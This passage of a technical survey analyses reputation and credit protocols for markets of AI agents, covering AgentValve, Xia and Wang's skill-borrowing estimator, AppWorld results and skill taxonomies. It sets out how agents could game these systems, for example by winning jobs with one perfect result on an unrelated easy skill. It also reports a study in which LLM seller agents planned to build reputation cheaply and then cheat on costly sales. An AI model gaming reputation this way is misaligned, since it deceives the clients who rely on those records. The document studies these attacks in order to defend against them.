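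Seuken and Parkes prevent unlimited profit by having A keep a balance for B. The balance falls whenever A works for somebody because of B's reports, and A eventually stops acting on those reports. A stricter version also lowers B's own score each time, which prevents even small gains. But an honest B then lowers its own score by recommending a good agent, so it may do better to report nothing. The stricter version therefore fails the condition about false reports.

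AgentValve can avoid these limits because the contract ties each rating to a recorded payment and the trust roots supply some initial trust. Seuken and Parkes explain that credit networks resist false identities because anyone who vouches for a false identity has to cover the losses it causes. In AgentValve, those losses reduce B's credit with A.

This penalty also affects honest agents. If B rates C's work positively, it creates a link through which A can pay C, and B loses credit if C then lets A down. B might therefore give good agents neutral ratings to protect itself. But a positive rating also makes it easier for B to hire C again, and the tests didn't examine which motive would be stronger.

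### Newcomers and refused payments

A newcomer has no incoming credit, so the contract would refuse any payment to it. In Bazaar, friends can vouch for a new user by risking their own links, or the user can leave a deposit that the marketplace returns later if the user hasn't cheated. In AgentValve, a new agent can pay a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of credit from a trust root, up to a limit set for that root.

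A dishonest newcomer that pays $20 for $20 of credit and then cheats clients of $20 has gained nothing. An honest newcomer has to earn the $20 back. A rival could also register a new client, hire the honest newcomer for $20 on the root's credit and rate the work negatively. The newcomer would keep the $20 payment but lose the credit it had bought.

Established agents can have honest payments refused too. In the eBay test, Bazaar would have wrongly flagged 1.1 to 4.7 per cent of honest sales, depending on the type of goods. But Post and colleagues included only people with at least five transactions in the 90 days, which left out newer and less active users, who are the most likely to lack credit.

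The problem was much worse in AgentValve's Ethereum network, where only 1.8 per cent of owner pairs had any path between them. The designers tried 100 payments between connected owners, each for about $12 or less. The contract could accept only 50, even with up to eight paths of ten links each. Of the others, 44 failed because no combination of paths had enough credit, and six failed because of the limits on path length and number. All 100 payments succeeded in the largest generated network, which was much denser. The agent market may eventually become that dense, but the Ethereum data are better evidence of how the protocol would work now.

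The Ethereum network also depended heavily on a few links. Removing the most important one left 12 per cent of connected pairs without a path. An attacker can block such a link by repeatedly reserving its credit and letting the deadline pass. The designers suggest shorter routes and limits on how much credit less-trusted clients can reserve, but leave the problem to future work.

### Losses that the price doesn't measure

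AgentValve measures A's loss by the price of the job, which can be far less than the harm. Suppose C's $8 summary of a contract leaves out a clause that makes the company liable for $2 million, and the company signs. AgentValve counts this as a loss of $8. C could also sell the contract's terms to a competitor, and the credit limit would not cover that harm either.

A could ask for a reservation equal to the possible harm instead of the price, but hardly any agent could support a reservation of $2 million, because the median link in the Ethereum network was worth about $12. The credit limit protects A best when the payment is the main thing at risk, such as when A buys data it can check on arrival.

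An agent with a lot of credit may still do poor work, because credit depends on the quantity of an agent's past work as well as its quality. Suppose D has paid C $5 each for 100 summaries over a direct link, and 30 of them were bad. The good summaries added $350 of credit and the bad ones removed $150, leaving $200. Another agent has done 20 summaries for D at the same price, all of them good, and has $100 of credit. The protocol would let A spend more on C, even though the other agent has the better record. A can use the maximum flow to limit what it spends, but it needs the record of results to choose which agent to hire.

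## Reputation earned on one skill and used for another

C's record may come mostly from work unlike the job A needs done. Suppose A wants an agent to enter the contract's deadlines in the company's calendar. C has 200 recorded jobs, but 180 were payments and only 20 involved a calendar. A could judge C by all 200 results, although most have little to do with calendars, or by the 20 calendar jobs alone, which are a small sample. A could also count the payments at a reduced weight, since both kinds of work require C to operate business software correctly. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies when each choice works best and how an attacker can exploit the reduced weight.

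### Too few results for each skill

EigenTrust and subjective logic help an agent that has little experience of its own and must rely on other agents' opinions. Xia and Wang treat their problem as different because they consider only tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as whether a payment reached the right person. A can use a checked result forwarded by B without having to trust B's judgement, as with other verifiable records. But A doesn't have enough results for each agent on each skill. With 50 agents and 20 skills there are 1,000 combinations, and many may have no results.

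This excludes summaries, translations and other writing, for which A still depends on raters' opinions. In those cases, A also has to decide how much a rating for one skill counts towards another.

### Borrowing results from related skills

Xia and Wang estimate an agent's ability on a skill as a weighted average of its results on all skills. Let n_j be the number of results the agent has on skill j, and x_j its average score on them, from 0 to 1. The estimate for skill k is

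T_k = Σⱼ w_kj n_j x_j / Σⱼ w_kj n_j.

The weight w_kj is 1 for results on skill k itself, β (a number from 0 to 1) for results on related skills, and 0 for the rest.

Suppose C has tried two tasks in Splitwise, an app for sharing expenses, and succeeded at one. It has also tried 20 tasks in Venmo, a payment app, and succeeded at 18. With β at 0.1, its estimate for Splitwise is

(1 + 0.1 × 18) / (2 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.70.

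Without borrowing, the estimate would be 0.50, and with β = 1 it would be 0.86. A single overall score gives every skill a weight of 1.

### Three conditions for borrowing

Xia and Wang compared these choices in a simulation with 12 agents and four skills, which formed two related pairs. They measured routing regret, which is how far the chosen agent's true ability falls below that of the best available agent, averaged over the skills. A score per skill with some borrowing did best under three conditions:

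- Agents differ greatly in what they are good at. If they don't, one overall score leads to nearly the same choices.
- Each agent has few results per skill. If it has many, its direct results are enough and borrowing adds little.
- The related skills are correlated, so that agents who are good at one tend to be good at the other. If they aren't, the borrowed results only add error.

When agents differed greatly and had one result per skill, regret was 0.107 with borrowing and 0.176 without it. When the skills were uncorrelated, borrowing at a fixed β made the choices slightly worse. Xia and Wang therefore also tested an adaptive version, which multiplies β by the measured correlation between two skills and borrows nothing if the correlation is negative.

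The third condition can conflict with the first. If all skills are strongly correlated, the same agents do best at all of them and A hardly needs separate scores. The method suits a market where skills form groups and an agent that does well in one group may do badly in another.

### Fourteen agents on AppWorld

To test whether real agents meet these conditions, Xia and Wang used published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps for simulated people. *HyperAgent* (2026) explains that AppWorld's tests check that the agent made the requested changes and no unintended ones. The results covered 14 agents, which combined four language models with several scaffolds, the software that organises a model's steps. Each agent had attempted the same 168 tasks. Xia and Wang labelled each task with its main app and treated each of the seven apps as a separate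 skill.

The best-performing agent varied by app. GPT-4 Turbo with the IPFunCall scaffold led on phone tasks. GPT-4o led on Venmo with the PlanExec scaffold and on Spotify with FullCodeRefl. The table shows what a client would have gained by choosing the best agent for each app.

| Agent chosen | Average score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The best overall, for every task | 0.743 | 48.8% |
| The best for each app | 0.784 | 54.2% |
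| The best for each task, with hindsight | 0.933 | 79.8% |

Xia and Wang turn this comparison into a check that a client can run on existing logs before building a system of separate scores. The logs pass if choosing an agent by skill would gain at least 0.03, choosing one by task with hindsight would gain at least 0.05, and no single agent leads on every skill. AppWorld's standard tasks pass, with gains of 0.041 and 0.190.

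The gain from choosing agents by skill is less certain than it looks, because the check used the same results to choose the best agents and to measure their advantage, so luck also counts as a gain. Suppose two agents each have a 50 per cent chance of completing any task, and each tries 24 tasks in each of seven apps. Choosing the agent with the better record in each app would appear, on average, to complete about 3.6 percentage points more tasks than choosing the one with the better overall record, even though the two are equally good at every task. The measured gain was 5.4 points. Chance could have contributed more or less than 3.6 points to it, because the real data came from 14 agents of unequal ability that all did the same tasks. AppWorld also builds its tasks in sets of three variants, so 24 of them provide less evidence than 24 independent tasks would.

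Xia and Wang repeated the check on tasks of each difficulty level and on a harder set of 380 tasks.

| Tasks | Results per agent and skill | Correlation between skills | Gain in score | Passes the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All standard tasks | 24 | 0.79 | 0.041 | Yes |
| Difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 | Yes |
| Difficulty 2 | 12 | 0.62 | 0.089 | Yes |
| Difficulty 3 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.059 | Yes |
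| Harder set | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 | No |

They attribute the differences to correlation, since the gain is smaller where skills are more strongly correlated. But the gain is also smaller where there are more results per skill, which would be expected if much of the gain were luck. Random error also lowers measured correlations, so the table isn't enough to separate the two explanations. A client could test them by choosing agents based on their results on half of the tasks and measuring the gain on the other half.

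The agents are also old, all using models from 2024 or earlier, and their success rates on the leaderboard *AppWorld Normal* run from 1.8 to 48.8 per cent. Qwen3-14B, a later and fairly small model, completes 73 per cent of tasks in a separate collection of results, Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, compared with 27 per cent for the GPT-4o version from May 2024. Xia and Wang expect the gain from separate scores to grow as markets fill with more specialised agents, but they can't test this with their data.

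Better evidence comes from human freelancers. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, analysed more than a million completed tasks on the freelance site oDesk. Their models used feedback by category to predict how well a worker would do next, and were up to 25 per cent more accurate than baselines built on the feedback scores. They conclude that the score a site shows for a worker should depend on the job the worker is applying for.

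### One perfect result on the wrong skill

Borrowing also lets an agent use an easy skill to get work that it can't do. Suppose C has completed one note-taking task perfectly and has never tried a phone task. If the two skills are related, C's estimate for phone tasks is

(β × 1 × 1) / (β × 1) = 1.

β appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The estimate is 1 whether β is 0.5 or 0.001. An honest agent with 23 successes in 24 phone tasks has an estimate below 1 and loses the job to C.

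Xia and Wang tested this on the AppWorld data by adding an attacker with perfect results on notes and no phone ability. Scores on the two skills correlated at 0.86 across the 14 agents, so borrowing between them seemed justified, and the pair had passed the check with a gain of 0.19. With β at 0.1, regret on phone tasks rose from 0 to 0.94 because the router chose the attacker, which would score 0, over an agent that scored about 0.94. The lowest β at which Xia and Wang report a successful attack is 0.05, but according to the formula the attack would succeed at any value above zero.

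The attacker's perfect average also distorted the check. It made the attacker look like the best agent overall, so using separate scores appeared to lose 0.06 instead of gaining 0.19. A client that ran the check after the attacker arrived might have given up separate scores.

Several obvious defences fail:

- A lower limit on β changes nothing, because β cancels.
- A limit on how many easy results count doesn't help, because one is enough.
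- The adaptive version fails because the two skills really are correlated among honest agents. The correlation multiplies β and cancels with it.
- Software can easily flag an agent with perfect results on one skill and none on the target skill, but flagging it has no effect unless the router then refuses to choose it.

The attacker can mislead A without lying, by presenting a true and properly attested record of a skill other than the one A needs. The exaggerating agents in Prakash's simulation made false claims, which an independent test could expose. In this case the note-taking result is real, and C can supply a valid signature and an execution record for it. Subjective logic requires all the links in a chain of trust to concern the same purpose, and A needs a similar rule for records it receives directly.

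Agents may exploit such gaps without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language models acted as sellers. When the researchers probed the sellers' plans, 23 per cent showed an intention to exploit "value imbalance", which usually means building a reputation on cheap sales and cheating on expensive ones. This figure doesn't measure how much the models would have gained.

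### Requiring direct evidence

The defence that worked in Xia and Wang's test was to ignore an agent's reputation on other skills until it had at least one result on the target skill. This brought regret from 0.94 back to 0 and left the honest agents' scores unchanged.

An attacker can get around the rule by attempting a phone task and failing. It then has direct evidence, so borrowing resumes, but the failure counts at full weight and each success on notes counts only a tenth. With 64 perfect results on notes, its estimate for phone tasks depends on the number of failures:

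| Failed phone tasks | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 / 7.4 = 0.86 |
| 2 | 6.4 / 8.4 = 0.76 |
| 4 | 6.4 / 10.4 = 0.62 |
| 8 | 6.4 / 14.4 = 0.44 |

With one failure, the attacker needed 64 note-taking results to win the phone tasks again. With two or more failures, 64 results weren't enough, and Xia and Wang didn't try more. But the estimate depends only on the ratio of successes to failures, so 128 results should make up for two failures. An attacker that can do easy tasks automatically and with little effort might accept this. The test also assumes that the attacker fails every phone task. An attacker that solved a single easy one would satisfy the rule and have an estimate of 1.

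The underlying fault is that the estimate takes no account of how little evidence there is. Subjective logic avoids this by starting from a base rate. With a base rate of one half, it amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. An attacker with one perfect result on notes then has an estimate for phone tasks of

(0.1 + 1) / (0.1 + 2) = 0.52.

An honest agent that averages 0.94 over 24 phone tasks has an estimate of about 0.91, even if it borrows nothing. The attacker would now need 87 perfect results on notes to overtake it. A limit on borrowed results also starts to work, because β no longer cancels. If borrowed results could never count for more than five direct ones, the attacker's estimate couldn't exceed 6/7, or 0.86. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labour market for agents, uses this kind of starting estimate for each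 type of task and gives recent results more weight.

Requiring direct evidence also disadvantages honest agents. An agent that is excellent at related work gets no credit for it on a new skill until somebody gives it a first job, and a borrowed reputation would be most useful before that job. A client can address this by offering a small trial task whose answer it already knows. In the labour-market simulation, agents that train for a type of task take a benchmark test in it, and the result updates their public reputation. Either method gives A direct evidence, provided the trial or test isn't much easier than the real job.

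### How narrowly to define a skill

Judging agents by skill requires somebody to divide work into skills first, and broad categories mix different abilities. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) compares an agent that has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate and a newer agent that has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, with an 85 per cent success rate on the audits. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, a single score would probably favour the agent with 500 tasks, although finding bugs isn't the same as finding weaknesses that an attacker could use. The paper's design gives each agent a separate record for each type of work, and results count only within their own type. The records also state how thoroughly the work was checked, since an automatic scan is weaker evidence than an expert's review.

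Even within a category that sounds narrow, an agent's success can depend on the app. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents identical phone tasks in different Android apps, such as setting an alarm for 6 p.m. in several clock apps. Eleven agents completed on average 38.7 per cent of tasks in the apps that an existing benchmark uses, but only 27.3 per cent in other apps of the same type. A person could complete every task in every app. The other apps may have been harder for agents in general, or the agents may have known the benchmark's apps from training. Either way, a good record under "clock" or "calendar" overstates what A can expect if the company uses a different app.

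But each narrow category contains little evidence. The table splits 200 results evenly across categories and shows the plausible range of C's true success rate in one category where C has done well.

| Number of categories | Results in one category | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 successes in 200 | 90–97% |
| 10 | 19 successes in 20 | 76–99% |
| 40 | 5 successes in 5 | 57–100% |

An agent scored in many categories will also have perfect records in some of them by chance. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance of five successes in a row, so with five tasks in each of 40 categories it would have about seven perfect records. If its operator may define the categories, or choose which ones to advertise, A will see those seven. Somebody other than the operator should therefore fix the categories before the results come in.

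A tree of skills offers a compromise. AGNTCY's *Open Agentic Schema Framework*, a shared format for describing agents, has one, and organisations can add private extensions to it. A client could record each result under the narrowest label and use the broader category above it only when the narrow one has too few results. The tree would determine which skills are related, but A would still have to measure whether agents that succeed at one skill also tend to succeed at the other. Two skills can be close together in the tree because their names are similar, even if they need different abilities.

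*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) avoids fixed categories, which would make an agent that specialises in biostatistics divide its reputation between medicine and data science. It turns the text of each interaction into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects, and expresses each agent's reputation in the same form, so that a client can compare its request with those reputations. In a test with 50 agents and ten requests, 78 per cent of the top five results came from the right field, compared with 74 per cent for a version with eight fixed categories. But the 78 per cent relied on 612 extra interactions that the fixed-category version couldn't use. With the same 70 interactions as that version, TrustFlow's main versions scored 68 to 72 per cent. The test measured only whether an agent belonged to the right field, not whether it did good work.

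Current protocols do little to connect results to skills. A2A leaves operators to describe skills in their own words. ERC-8004 has allowed raters to name the skill they are rating since the first draft by De Rossi and colleagues, but doesn't require it. A later draft added two optional tags. According to SATI's guide, they are optional so that different communities can develop their own categories. The guide's example tags are mostly measurements, such as uptime, rather than kinds of work.

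Even a rating with skill labels may not be about those skills. QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating of 93 for "accuracy" on Base, labelled with anomaly detection and blockchain analysis. In the attached description, the rater reports reviewing the agent's registration and card and confirming that it responded. A different agent on QuickNode has a rating of 79 for "accuracy", with the same description but a label for coordinating tasks. A program that sorted ratings by label would count the 93 as evidence that the agent detects anomalies well, although the rater doesn't describe testing this.

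Difficulty matters as much as the type of task. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs, and they propose replacing a single score with signed credentials for specific contexts. C could have 50 verified successes under "calendar", all for adding one event, when A needs it to enter 40 deadlines that depend on each other. If each record described the task, including the app, the number of steps and how the result was checked, A could select the jobs that resemble its own. It would usually find only a few and have to decide how much weight to give the others.
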